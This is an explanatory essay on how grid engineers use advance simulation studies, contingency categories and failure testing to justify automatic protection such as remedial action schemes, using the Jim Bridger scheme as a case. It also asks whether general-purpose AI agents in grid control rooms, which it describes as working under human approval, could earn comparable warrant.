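# Advance simulation studies as grounds for automatic grid actions, and whether general-purpose AI can have an equivalent

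## How grids act automatically, and why engineers allow it

An electric power grid carries electricity from generators to customers through transmission lines, transformers and switches. Supply and demand have to match at every moment. The grid's frequency, the rate at which its voltage alternates, is normally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. It falls when customers draw more power than generators supply and rises when they draw less. Operators in control rooms schedule generation, watch alarms and switch equipment in and out of service, but much of the grid's protective equipment acts automatically, without their approval. It disconnects lines, shuts down generating units and blacks out neighborhoods, sometimes in less than a second.

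Engineers allow automatic grid actions largely because they have already simulated the triggering conditions and the responses. Somebody now has to make a similar decision about which actions AI systems may take unattended, since these systems can increasingly act as well as give answers. Grid protection is a reasonable place to look for a standard, because engineers there have long used evidence gathered in advance to decide what machines may do on their own.

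### Why some actions cannot wait for a person

When lightning strikes a transmission line, it can cause a short circuit, or *fault*, which makes current surge far above its normal level. A *relay*, a device that measures electrical quantities at its own location, detects the surge and signals a circuit breaker to open, which cuts the line off from the grid. The whole sequence typically takes a few cycles of the alternating current, each lasting about 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz. If an operator had to open the breaker, the fault would damage equipment and disturb generators over a wide area while the operator was still reading the alarm.

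Clearing the fault can create another problem if it disconnects a heavily loaded line. The lines between a grid's generators keep them turning in step. Without that line, generators at one end may speed up relative to the rest until they lose step, and other equipment then disconnects in turn. The *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) from WECC, which oversees reliability on the western North American grid, gives the time available to stop such problems. Fast instability usually allows less than one second, and sometimes only a few cycles. A slow voltage collapse may allow several seconds, and an overloaded line, which takes time to heat up, may allow several minutes.

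The shorter time limits rule out the control room's central computer as well as human operators. That computer typically collects readings from substations every 2 to 4 seconds, so the round trip from measurement to command takes at least 4 seconds. WECC therefore considers it too slow for fast instability and suggests it only for problems that leave 6 to 10 seconds or more. When an overload leaves several minutes to respond, an operator can often lower the output of one power plant and raise another's, so automation is a choice rather than a physical necessity.

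### Relays, load shedding and remedial action schemes

*Underfrequency load shedding* protects the grid as a whole against a shortage of power, whereas a fault relay protects one piece of equipment. If a large power plant fails and frequency keeps falling, relays in many substations disconnect one block of customers when frequency passes a first set value and another block at the next. A relay in a suburban substation might open the breakers that feed a few thousand homes. It acts on frequency alone, with no information about which plant failed or why.

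A *remedial action scheme* (RAS) usually links several sites. When a region is exporting a lot of power over a few lines and one of them fails, the region's generators may fall out of step with the rest of the grid. A RAS can detect that the line has opened and immediately trip (disconnect) some of those generators, as the scheme at the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming does. Other schemes disconnect customers or split the grid along planned boundaries.

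The official definition of a remedial action scheme (RAS), approved by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and in effect since April 2017, begins, "A scheme designed to detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions". "Predetermined" means that somebody has decided which conditions will trigger the scheme before it goes into service. In a condition that nobody considered, the scheme may do nothing, or it may respond as though the condition were one on its list. The definition excludes ordinary fault relays. It also excludes load shedding by relays that work independently in separate substations, which other standards cover, but load shedding under central control typically counts as a RAS.

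Utilities often choose these schemes to save money. WECC explains that a RAS is usually cheaper than a major new line or power plant, and quicker to permit and build. The grid then depends on the scheme, because it may carry more power than would be safe otherwise.

Most schemes are *event-based*. They detect a specific event, such as the opening of a particular line, and carry out the action that engineers planned for it without waiting to see how the grid reacts. Some infer the event from a sudden change in a measured quantity, such as the power flowing on a line. *Response-based* schemes measure how the grid is behaving, whatever the cause, and fit their action to it, so they depend less on engineers having foreseen the event. They can be the better design where a gradual increase in action is acceptable. But they can't act until the grid has started to go wrong, which makes them slower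 than event-based schemes, and WECC warns that they are usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe disturbance.

### What engineers study beforehand

Engineers call a possible event of this sort a *contingency*. NERC, which sets reliability standards for most of North America, defines it in its *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) as the unexpected failure or outage of a component, such as a generator, line or circuit breaker. A contingency's effect on the grid depends on the *operating point*, which is the pattern of demand, generation, power flows and equipment in service at that moment. Losing a particular line may do no harm when the grid is lightly loaded, but under heavy load it may overload neighboring lines or make generators unstable.

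To find out which of these will happen, engineers use *dynamic simulation*, a calculation of how voltages, frequency and machines move in the seconds after a disturbance. They start a computer model of the grid at a chosen operating point, remove the line or generator in question, and solve the model's equations forward in small time steps. If the result is unacceptable, they add a corrective action and run the case again to find out how much action they need and how soon.

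The basic test for a grid is the *N-1 rule*. A grid with N elements in service must survive the loss of any one of them. "Survive" means that generators stay in step, the failure does not spread, and voltages and power flows remain within their limits. The rule gives engineers a finite list to check at any one operating point. A grid with 10,000 lines, transformers and generators has 10,000 possible single losses. Engineers cannot list every operating point, because demand and generation vary continuously, and two elements can also fail together. They use RAS for single losses that the grid would not otherwise survive, and for credible combinations of losses.

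A scheme that tripped generators after every line outage would often do so needlessly, because on many days the grid would have coped. Many schemes therefore act only after *arming*, which means making the scheme ready when current conditions are ones in which its action would be needed. The studies supply the thresholds for arming, such as a certain flow of power on the critical lines. Either a computer arms the scheme automatically or a dispatcher arms it by hand on a recommendation. So a person may help decide, minutes or hours ahead, whether the scheme can act, even where nobody could intervene once an outage occurs.

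### Where the justification comes from

We can call the evidence available before deployment that justifies letting a device or system act unattended its *warrant*. The obvious source of warrant for a RAS is advance study. Simulation studies identify the problem, the action that would correct it and the maximum time available, and WECC derives a scheme's operating requirements from them. At least three other things may also supply warrant, but they are easy to overlook because they usually accompany the study.

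One reason engineers allow this is that the device is simple. A relay that compares a current with a threshold can behave in so few ways that a technician can test most of them on a bench. WECC advises RAS designers to minimize complexity for similar reasons, although large schemes can be elaborate. Some have two separate sets of three controllers, and in each set two of the three must agree before the scheme acts.

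Engineers also need less evidence for a device that can do little harm. The rules for RAS include a "limited impact" class for schemes that could not cause or contribute to spreading outages, instability or voltage collapse, either by failing to act or by acting when they should not (*inadvertent operation*). These schemes may not need duplicate equipment. However, someone still has to show that the effect is limited, which on a large grid generally takes a separate study.

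Engineers also rely on service records. Large numbers of fault relays have operated for decades, and engineers know a good deal about how they fail. For RAS, WECC calls for time stamps accurate to one millisecond on the steps of each operation, so that engineers can later judge whether the scheme acted correctly. But WECC also describes these schemes as unique and customized, so engineers can learn little about a new one from the records of the others.

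Engineers' reasons for trusting an automatic device vary with the device. An ordinary fault relay is simple, has a long history, and normally disconnects only one piece of equipment. A new RAS that can disconnect several generating units at once has a short record and a large effect, so engineers have to rely much more on the study. Load shedding is harder to place because its relays are very simple, but their combined effect may be to black out a large part of a region. It is therefore an open question how much of engineers' trust comes from advance study and how much comes from other sources. The answer matters for any comparison with AI, because if engineers trust relays mainly for their simplicity, no amount of simulation will justify the same trust in a complicated AI system.

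### What AI agents do in control rooms now

A *general-purpose AI agent* is a system that accepts goals in language, chooses its own information and tools, and acts. It is built on a broadly trained model, usually a large language model. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe agents that break a request into parts, select and call software tools, and repeat the process as results come in. Grid operators have much longer experience with narrower models, which take fixed inputs and return outputs such as a forecast of tomorrow's demand. These models still account for many of the established uses. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the regional reliability body Texas RE, lists demand forecasting, drone inspection of lines, vegetation monitoring and estimates of how much power a line can carry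 in current conditions.

AI agents are in daily use at at least one control organization, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines must ask before taking equipment out of service, and CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that a group of agents now goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies the software, so the figures come from the vendor. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* also describes a modest purpose for the tool, which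 was to improve the workflow rather than make predictions.

Some AI agents run the same kind of study that justifies automatic protection. At the French transmission operator RTE, Picault and Goubet had an agent load a grid model, create the contingencies and run an N-1 analysis, on standard test cases and on networks of realistic size. They call these tests preliminary, report no accuracy measurements yet, and want agents to assist experts, not replace them. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) describes a similar design, in which agents operate established simulation software. An agent's error could still reach the grid through a bad study, but only if an engineer missed it.

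For the more delicate work of real-time operation, Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, shows an alarm assistant under development at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. When alarms flood in, it proposes steps such as recalculating the power flows or changing the output of generators, and the operator answers yes or no to each. The organizations that run grids seem in no hurry to drop this approval step. Khan (2026) wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." Khan is chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states.

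The present arrangement may change, and its extent is not fully known. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered companies to file a complete inventory of their AI uses because, Utility Dive reported, the extent of those uses was unclear. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expected adoption to outpace regulation. They suggest that actions with severe consequences, such as autonomous protection, may need fallback and manual modes. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without such a reconstruction, an AI system can hardly build up the service record that engineers expect of a RAS.

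Data centers, the grid's newest customers, create pressure for more automation because they can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds (PNNL, 2026). A researcher at PNNL, a US national laboratory that is testing AI tools for operators with Amazon, argues that people cannot keep up and need automated tools, including AI. This argument supports fast automation in general better than it supports agents, because an agent that has to gather data, run a simulation and interpret the result will typically need seconds or minutes, far too long to do a relay's job. Agents are more likely to be useful for the decisions that operators now make in the minutes after a disturbance, when an agent has time to act but a person may not have time to check everything it proposes.

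An agent with that authority would have no table of triggers and responses. If told in ordinary language to relieve an overload, it could meet any operating point, consult any data its tools can reach, and make a sequence of switching and generation changes that nobody had tried before. The study behind a RAS begins from a list of conditions and actions. Engineers could not write such a list for this agent, so what could take the study's place?

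## Choosing which conditions to simulate

Grid engineers cannot write a complete list of conditions either, because elements can fail in combination. On a grid with 10,000 elements, a computer that takes one second per simulation can simulate the loss of each element on its own in under three hours. The same computer would need 579 days for the roughly 50 million possible pairs (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2) and about 5,300 years for the roughly 167 billion possible triples.

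A thousand computers would finish the pairs in 14 hours, but the triples would still take more than five years. These times are for a single operating point. Studying every pair at every hour of one year would multiply the work by 8,760. The count also leaves out differences in how each failure happens, such as whether a short circuit involves one of a line's three conductors or all three, and whether the breakers open on time.

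Engineers simulate only a tiny fraction of the conditions that could occur. Whether their study justifies an automatic action depends on how they choose those conditions and how much they can infer from them about the rest.

### The events that planners must study

In North America, the choice starts with a table in NERC's standard *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001). The table sorts the events that planners must prepare for into eight categories. The current version of the standard, 5.1, became enforceable in July 2023, according to Texas RE's *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024).

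| Category | What fails | Example | In this example, may the plan cut off other customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | The forecast summer peak, with no outage | No |
| P1 | One element | A short circuit disables a generator | No, with small exceptions |
| P2 | One element, including equipment inside a substation | A fault on a busbar, the conductor where several lines meet | Only at 300 kilovolts (kV) or below |
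| P3 | A generator, then another element after operators have adjusted the grid | A line fails while a generating unit is out of service | No, with small exceptions |
| P4 | A faulted element, plus a breaker that sticks closed | A line faults, its breaker jams, and breakers farther away disconnect its neighbors too | Only at 300 kV or below |
| P5 | A faulted element, plus a protection component that has no backup | A transformer faults and its only relay does not respond | Only at 300 kV or below |
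| P6 | Two elements in turn, with adjustments in between | A line fails, operators adjust the grid, and a second line fails | Yes |
| P7 | Two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | A tower collapses | Yes |

"Other customers" here means people who would still have had power after the failure itself. In every category except P0, planners may accept a blackout for customers whose only supply ran through the failed equipment. The exceptions for P1 and P3 cannot exceed 75 megawatts (MW) in the United States, and planners must first review them openly with the people affected.

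The grid must survive events in every category in much the same sense as under the N-1 rule, but the requirements for generators vary. After a P1 event, no generator may fall out of step with the grid, not counting any that a RAS trips on purpose. After a P2 to P7 event, a generator may fall out of step, but the resulting power swings must not trip other transmission equipment.

If a simulation shows that the grid would fail one of these tests, the planner has to produce a plan to correct the problem. That plan could include a new line or a RAS, so the study that reveals the problem may also lead to the automatic scheme.

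NERC also lists *extreme events*, for which planners have much weaker obligations. These events include the loss of every line along a shared route, a whole substation, or two power stations that depend on the same gas pipeline, as well as wildfires, hurricanes and successful cyberattacks. Planners must simulate the ones they expect to be most severe. If a simulation shows outages spreading, they must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful, but need not adopt any. Planners can therefore comply with the standard while knowing of events that would black out a region.

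Whether an event belongs to one group or the other depends partly on timing. If two transmission lines fail an hour apart and operators have adjusted the grid in between, the event belongs to P6 and the grid must survive it. If the same two lines fail before anyone can make adjustments, the event counts as extreme. This is awkward for automatic schemes, because nobody has time to help in the second case.

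### How engineers shorten the list

The categories reflect judgments about which failures are credible together. If every element on the 10,000-element grid failed once a year, independently of the others, two particular lines would fail within ten minutes of each other about once in 26,000 years. Simulating the loss of two circuits on the same towers is a much better use of a planner's time, because one tower collapse can disable both.

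However, by the same arithmetic, with 50 million pairs on the grid, the two elements of some pair would fail within ten minutes of each other about 1,900 times a year. Most of these coincidences would be harmless, because the two elements would be far apart and have little effect on each other. So planners can't ignore unrelated pairs only because each pair is unlikely to fail; they also need some reason to think that the pairs they ignore would do little damage.

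NERC leaves much of the choice of events to the planner, who picks those in each category that are likely to have the more severe effects and keeps a written rationale. Neighboring planners must coordinate so that they don't both overlook a failure just across a boundary. ENTSO-E's *Dynamic Security Assessment (DSA)* (2017), a guide from the association of European transmission operators, recommends drawing contingencies from experience and from software that looks for likely starting points of a cascade. Operators can also build their own "what if" cases, and AI agents might help find them.

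Engineers can screen pairs of branches with a fast approximate calculation to find dangerous ones that experience would miss. Li, Shetye and colleagues did this in *Towards the Automation of Remedial Action Schemes Design*, using a fictitious but realistic grid laid out over a map of Texas. The grid's 3,206 branches make about 5.1 million pairs, and they considered it unrealistic to include them all.

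Their screening tool uses *line outage distribution factors*, each of which is the share of a failed line's power that shifts to another particular line. Suppose line A is carrying 400 MW when it fails, and the factor for line B is 0.3. Line B picks up an extra 120 MW. If line B was already carrying 500 MW and its emergency limit is 600 MW, it is now overloaded at 620 MW, and the case deserves a closer look.

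The factor depends only on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. To find it, engineers work out how power would flow if they sent 1 MW into the grid at one end of line A and took it out at the other. Say that 0.6 MW would travel along A and 0.12 MW along B. They divide B's share by the part that would not use A, so the factor is 0.12 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.3. This calculation takes far less work than simulating the seconds after a failure.

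Li and colleagues used the tool to select the P6 pairs that pushed a line over its limit. For P7, they took double-line outages at 161 kV and above. They then simulated 20 seconds of grid behavior for each case, in half-cycle time steps, and treated a case as needing a RAS if any monitored line stayed overloaded.

The approximation ignores losses and treats changes in flow as proportional to changes in power. That suits Li and colleagues' search for overloads. But it is little help in predicting whether voltage will collapse or generators will fall out of step, so the search could drop a pair that caused only those problems before anyone simulated it properly. ENTSO-E warns that real incidents have shown the limits of checking only the steady flows.

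European rules, which ENTSO-E reproduces, base the amount of dynamic study on which limit the grid would reach first. If lines would overload before the grid became unstable, operators can rely on stability studies done well in advance, because staying within the ordinary limits also keeps the grid away from instability. If instability would come first, operators must assess stability at every stage of operational planning, and again soon after any significant change in the grid.

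Engineers must also limit the number of operating points. TPL-001 requires stability studies at peak and off-peak demand, each for one of the next five years. For each study, planners must vary at least one assumption, such as demand, power transfers or the mix of generators, by enough to put the grid under measurable stress. They must also study selected known outages. Even then, a study that meets the standard may cover only a handful of operating points.

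Planners simulate stressed cases because a grid that passes them should also pass milder ones. Under NERC's standard, for example, if the grid passes a test with a short circuit across all three conductors of a line, planners need not repeat the test with a short circuit from one conductor to the ground. The three-conductor fault generally disturbs nearby generators more because it blocks more of their output.

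Planners can still choose cases that are not stressed enough. Kang (2025), in *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, explains that TPL-001 had a gap in its coverage of extreme heat and cold. FERC (2025) approved the new standard, TPL-008-1, which requires planners to build cases from at least 40 years of temperature data and repeat the assessment at least every five years.

### From tested cases to untested ones

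For a comparison with AI, having good reason to infer what will happen in untested cases matters more than having a complete list of cases. Grid engineers often have good reason, because they understand the physics well. Current divides among lines according to known laws, and a generator's rotor speeds up whenever its turbine supplies more power than the grid takes. When engineers move to an untested operating point, they put new numbers into the same equations.

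The results also tend to change gradually as stress increases. For example, a generator might be connected to a large grid by a line that can carry at most twice the generator's rated output. A fault at the generator's terminals stops it from delivering any power, and its rotor accelerates until breakers clear the fault. If the breakers take too long, the generator falls out of step with the grid. A textbook method finds the time limit by comparing the energy the rotor gains during the fault with the energy the grid can absorb afterwards.

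This example assumes that the rotor stores as much energy as the generator produces in four seconds at full output, and that the line returns to service after the fault. The breakers then have 322 milliseconds to clear the fault at 60 percent output, 247 at 80 percent and 192 at full output. An engineer who had calculated only the limits at 80 percent and full output might guess that the limit at 90 percent is halfway between them, at about 219 milliseconds. The full calculation gives 218. If the breakers are fast enough at full output, they are also fast enough at any lower output.

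Gradual change also lets engineers search for the point where the grid starts to fail. Suppose it survives the loss of a line when 2,000 MW is flowing but not when 3,000 MW is. They simulate 2,500 MW, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change from survival to failure, and so on. Ten simulations narrow the gap from 1,000 MW to about 1 MW. Engineers can then arm a RAS at a somewhat lower flow, to leave a margin. The search is harder when several quantities vary at once, so engineers may instead sample many operating points, as they did for the Jim Bridger scheme.

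### Where the inference fails

When equipment trips at a threshold, a small change in conditions can abruptly change the result. ENTSO-E gives the example of small generators, such as rooftop solar panels, that disconnect when frequency reaches 50.2 hertz. Engineers might simulate two sudden power surpluses on a European grid, with frequency peaking at 50.15 hertz in one and 50.19 hertz in the other, and find that the grid recovers smoothly from both. Those results would not show that a slightly larger surplus could make a great many small generators disconnect at once, turning the surplus into a shortage.

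Engineers can catch such jumps if they include the devices in the model. NERC requires them to simulate generators tripping when voltage falls too low and lines tripping when power swings would trigger their relays, but it accepts generic relay models as well as models of the actual relays. ENTSO-E reports that simulations usually represent only some kinds of protection. For the rest, engineers write the expected behavior into the description of the event, so a relay that would malfunction on the real grid works correctly in the simulation.

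Low demand can sometimes stress a grid more than peak demand. When a power plant fails, the energy stored in the remaining spinning generators slows the fall in frequency. Many generators are running at peak demand, but there may be few on a windy night when demand is low. Most wind turbines and solar panels add little or nothing to this stored energy unless their controls are designed to help.

When a grid loses generation, its frequency initially falls at a rate equal to its normal frequency times the power lost, divided by twice the energy stored in its generators. Suppose a 60-hertz grid loses 1,000 MW. If its generators store 200,000 megawatt-seconds at peak demand, frequency begins to fall by 0.15 hertz per second. If they store 80,000 at night, it falls by about 0.38 hertz per second, and automatic devices have less than half as long to respond. NERC's off-peak requirement helps, but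 "off-peak" covers thousands of hours with very different mixes of generation.

This also complicates the search for the point of failure. If a grid is safe at moderate demand but fails when demand is very low or very high, a search that starts with one safe case and one failing case will find only one of the two limits.

Simulations are least dependable when the grid is close to collapse. ENTSO-E notes that voltages and other quantities can move outside the range in which the model is valid, especially as a grid starts to split. It also warns that a grid can appear to have settled while it is slowly becoming unstable, so a simulation that stops too early may record a success.

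The grid's response to disturbances has also become harder to model because solar farms, batteries and many wind farms connect through inverters, electronic devices whose behavior depends heavily on their control software and settings. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* (2025) calls the spread of these inverters a significant risk to reliability and lists TPL-001 among the standards to revise. The revised version, TPL-001-6, received nearly 88 percent approval in its ballot, and Texas RE's *NERC Standards Review Forum (NSRF) Public Meeting Agenda* (2026) shows it going to NERC's board in October 2026.

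Old studies lose their value as evidence as the grid changes. Under TPL-001, planners can reuse a study for up to five years, or longer if they can show that its results still hold. They cannot reuse it at all once the part of the grid it represents has changed materially.

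## Fixing the response to each condition and testing the scheme's own failures

Once engineers have chosen which conditions to simulate, they have to decide what an automatic scheme will do in each one and allow for the scheme itself failing. The RAS at the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming is a good example because its owner, its builder and a national laboratory have all described how it works and how they studied it.

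*PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) describes a plant with four coal-fired units of 530 MW each, far from most of the people who use its power. Three 345 kV lines carry most of the output west toward Idaho, Oregon and Washington. They cross 240 miles of rugged, high ground, and faults occur about four times every five weeks.

Losing one of these lines while the plant is running near full output could make its generators fall out of step, so the RAS trips one or more of them within a fraction of a second. With the scheme in service, the path west of the plant is rated at 2,400 MW. If the scheme is completely out of service, operators must cut the plant's output to 1,300 MW, about 800 MW less than the four units can produce. PacifiCorp, which operates the plant, therefore depends on the scheme even on days when it trips no generators.

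### From a grid state to a choice of units

Engineers have worked out coefficients that the scheme's controllers use to calculate a response, instead of writing a separate instruction for every condition the plant might meet.

The calculation is mainly used to find an *arming level* for each event, the power flow above which the scheme must trip generation if that event occurs. A three-phase short circuit close to the plant has a lower arming level than the milder and more common fault between one conductor and the ground, because the grid can withstand the more severe fault only when the plant is sending out less power. The arming level also changes when other lines or equipment are already out of service.

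To find the current arming levels, the controllers combine all existing outages into a single *system state*. They use this state to look up eight coefficients in one of four tables, one for each season. A formula then combines the coefficients with measurements such as the plant's output and the flows on several lines. For most purposes, the controllers then subtract the arming level from the power flowing west and have to trip at least the difference.

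Suppose the four units are producing 500, 490, 470 and 440 MW, and all 1,900 MW is flowing west. The calculation below uses invented arming levels.

| Event | Arming level | Generation to trip | Closest choice of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line lost after a single-phase fault | 2,000 MW | None | None |
| One line lost after a three-phase fault near the plant | 1,450 MW | 450 MW | The 470 MW unit |
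| Two lines lost together | 1,000 MW | 900 MW | The 470 MW and 440 MW units |

The controllers recalculate up to 64 arming levels every 200 milliseconds and store the resulting actions in a table of this kind. When relays report that a line has gone out of service, the controllers only have to find the right row. Operators can see the table at any time and can choose which units the scheme should trip.

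Fan, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization*, count more than 600 grid states and 38 contingencies in the scheme's logic, or at least 22,800 combinations. Elsewhere their report gives 33 contingencies, which would make at least 19,800. Within each combination, the flows can also vary continuously. The formula covers those variations, so the scheme depends on an inference from studied operating points to unstudied ones.

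This scheme is much more complex than a relay that compares one current with one threshold. PacifiCorp replaced two earlier versions, each time with a more complex one, to avoid tripping units needlessly. If a scheme does not monitor some condition, its designers have to assume the worst about it, so the older versions sometimes tripped units that could safely have kept running. The added complexity means that PacifiCorp has to rely more on studies and testing to justify the scheme.

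### Too little, too much and too late

Studies set a minimum response, a maximum response and a deadline for each contingency. The minimum is the smallest action that lets the grid meet its performance requirements. WECC advises designers to add a margin so that the grid gets at least the minimum even if part of the scheme fails.

*Wide Area Special Protection* describes a case in which engineers used studies to set the exact amount of load to disconnect. An upgrade was going to add 120 MW to one generating unit's output. The engineers found that losing two units at the higher output could overload the lines between California and Oregon and pull the region's frequency slightly below 59.75 hertz. They solved the problem with a scheme that disconnects 120 MW of customer load, the same amount the upgrade added.

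Beyond a certain point, a larger response makes things worse. If a scheme disconnects too many customers, voltage can rise above its limit. If it trips too much generation, frequency falls, and underfrequency relays may black out customers across the region. WECC therefore caps the generation that a RAS may trip at the largest loss for which the western grid has planned, unless the scheme also disconnects enough customers to make up for the excess. The danger from low frequency comes 5 to 10 seconds after the event, later than engineers normally look when they study whether generators stay in step. They could therefore miss a blackout caused by a response that passes that study.

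At Jim Bridger, the scheme can trip only whole units, so it usually has to trip more generation than the calculation requires. Each trip of a 530 MW coal unit is expensive and makes the unit less reliable. The designers limited the scheme to tripping two units at once and added several features to stop it from tripping more than necessary.

One of these features is a deliberate delay. A fault on a single conductor can spread to the others before breakers clear it. If the scheme responded to the single-conductor fault immediately, it might trip a small unit and then have to trip another when the fault spread. By waiting briefly, it can choose one unit large enough in either case. The scheme also subtracts any generation it has tripped in the previous five seconds, so that it doesn't respond twice to the same shortage of transmission capacity.

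The minimum and the maximum can also conflict. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the scheme needs to trip two units, but tripping any available pair would split the plant's substation into disconnected parts. The scheme then trips only the coal unit with the highest output, however much generation the calculation requires. Engineers decided in advance to accept the risk of tripping too little generation rather than the risk of splitting the substation.

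The deadline is shortest for a fault on several conductors close to the plant. The generator's breaker has to open within five cycles, or 83 milliseconds, of the start of the fault. The line relays take about 16 milliseconds and the breaker about 25, and the designers gave the RAS 20, for a total of about 61 milliseconds. This leaves a small reserve. The signal takes longer to arrive from distant lines, but studies showed that the grid could tolerate the extra delay.

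### What a restudy revealed about the models

The present scheme went into service in 2009, with settings drawn from a limited set of conservative values in the previous scheme and from engineering judgment. Fan and colleagues write that the coefficients came from engineers' experience and manual tuning, which made them very conservative and hard to maintain. Conservative settings also led to unnecessary trips, and a technical review in 2011 found that restoring generation afterward was a significant expense. The estimated benefit of better settings was several hundred thousand dollars a year.

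Fan and colleagues, most of them at the national laboratory PNNL, set out to derive the coefficients more systematically. They drew 365 target operating points from a year of operating data, which contained 17,520 sets of measurements. The targets kept the original spread of values and the relationships between them, such as the tendency of two flows to rise together.

They then needed a complete model of the western grid for each target. They started from a 2017 planning case for heavy summer demand and changed the power flows step by step, generating 11,670 cases. Of the 365 targets, 295 had a case within 20 MW and counted as matched. From each matched case, the team raised the flow on the path in steps of 20 MW to find the highest flow at which the grid could still withstand a fault. Voltage had to recover above 80 percent after breakers cleared the fault. At substations serving customers,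 it also could not stay below 70 percent of its earlier value for more than 30 cycles, or below 80 percent for more than two seconds.

A dynamic simulation has to begin from a steady state, with every generator model holding its starting output until the simulated fault. Only 116 of the 295 series of cases were fit for dynamic simulation. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the failures to inaccurate or outdated models in the planning cases for the western grid. Correcting those models was outside the scope of their work.

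So the team obtained stability results for only 116 of its targets, less than a third. The 70 unmatched targets resulted from a limitation in how it generated cases. The other 179 missing results are more troubling, because planners throughout the region rely on planning cases of this kind. The 116 targets with results may also not be typical of the year. If the models failed mostly when certain plants were running, for instance, the new coefficients would be least reliable in those conditions.

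The team fitted the coefficients to these results with multiple linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of measurements that best predicts the limit. The regression outperformed a neural network, and Fan and colleagues attributed this to the shortage of data. They checked the formula's predictions against 12 randomly selected simulation results. This check did not test how accurately the simulations represented the grid.

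To answer that question, engineers must *validate* the model by comparing its predictions with measurements from real disturbances. A model can start smoothly, run without errors and still be wrong. The PNNL team found that measured power flows matched those in the grid operator's computer model for the conditions the team examined, but this is stronger evidence that the model gets steady flows right than that it predicts behavior during a fault. The team also identified past events in which the scheme had operated. Engineers at Peak Reliability, which then oversaw the western grid, re-created these events in a simulator to produce test signals, so the signals still depended on a model.

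Fan and colleagues reported that in 2019 no standard or regulation existed for validating a RAS, although the industry had begun to check models of individual power plants against recorded disturbances. Fan and colleagues considered simulation the best method available for Jim Bridger because nobody could test the scheme on the live grid without a second, standalone RAS. Even with one, a full test of the most severe event would mean deliberately short-circuiting a heavily loaded 345 kV line.

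Real faults test the scheme about 40 times a year. Most are single-phase faults that occur while the plant is below the arming level, so the correct response is to do nothing. PacifiCorp can therefore quickly build a record of the scheme not acting when it shouldn't, but it learns much more slowly how the scheme handles severe faults at high output, which are the main reason for having the scheme.

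The controllers are easier to test than the grid model. Engineers can connect them to a simulator that replays measurements from past or invented events and records which units the controllers would trip. For a major upgrade, PacifiCorp's planners specified the correct action in each of 130 test cases. Shah and colleagues report that the tests exposed some scenarios in which the scheme's actions had to change. Such tests are good at catching programming errors, but if the planners' simulations are wrong, the actions they specify may be wrong too, and a controller can pass by taking them.

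### When the scheme itself fails

A broken component could stop a scheme from acting or make it act at the wrong time, even if the study behind it was perfect. Planners' ordinary studies may not cover such failures. When US regulators were considering new rules for RAS, NERC and a group of grid operators told them that planners working under the standard TPL-001 assume every RAS operates correctly. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) records these comments and approves a separate standard, PRC-012-2, that covers failures of the schemes themselves.

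Regions previously reviewed RAS in their own ways, and some used their own definitions. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, counted 552 schemes across North America in about 2016, 282 of them in the West. Both helped draft the new standard.

The standard requires the grid to withstand the failure of any one component of a scheme when the scheme should act. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* describes a power plant that a three-phase fault would make unstable unless a RAS trips one of its units. If one broken relay could stop the RAS, the fault would make the plant unstable, and the design would not meet the standard.

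The usual solution is to duplicate the equipment, and Jim Bridger has two complete systems, each with three voting controllers. Miller and colleagues calculate that it would take four very specific device failures to leave the scheme unable to reach a decision.

Designers can also arm a scheme to do more than is needed. If a scheme has to disconnect 200 MW of demand and signals five sites with 50 MW each, it will still disconnect 200 MW when one site fails to respond. But all five will usually respond, so planners must also make sure that disconnecting 250 MW does no harm.

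The standard also requires planners to test for inadvertent operation, where the scheme acts without cause. The grid must remain stable, outages must not spread, and voltages and power flows must stay within their limits. This test matters because automatic actions have made real disturbances worse.

Planners have to consider only inadvertent operation that a single malfunctioning component could cause. An earlier version of the rule had no such restriction. Henneberg and Erwin explain that the change encourages designs with security features such as two-out-of-three voting. A design passes if no single component can trigger the scheme.

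Voting protects a scheme well against a broken part but poorly against a mistake that all the controllers share. The three controllers in each Jim Bridger system run similar logic. If a study produced a wrong coefficient and engineers loaded it into all three, the controllers would vote for the same wrong action. Reviewers and testers have to catch such errors, because the single-component test will not.

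Duplicate equipment can itself cause wrong actions. Jim Bridger's two systems measure power with separate instruments, whose readings differ slightly. When a unit's output is close to a threshold, the systems may choose different units and trip two generators instead of one. Miller and colleagues found in testing that the systems disagreed quite often. They added supervisory computers that compare the planned actions and, if these differ, allow only the system with fewer equipment problems to act. The comparison takes about 12 milliseconds, so the scheme waits 16 milliseconds after tripping a unit before it responds to another event.

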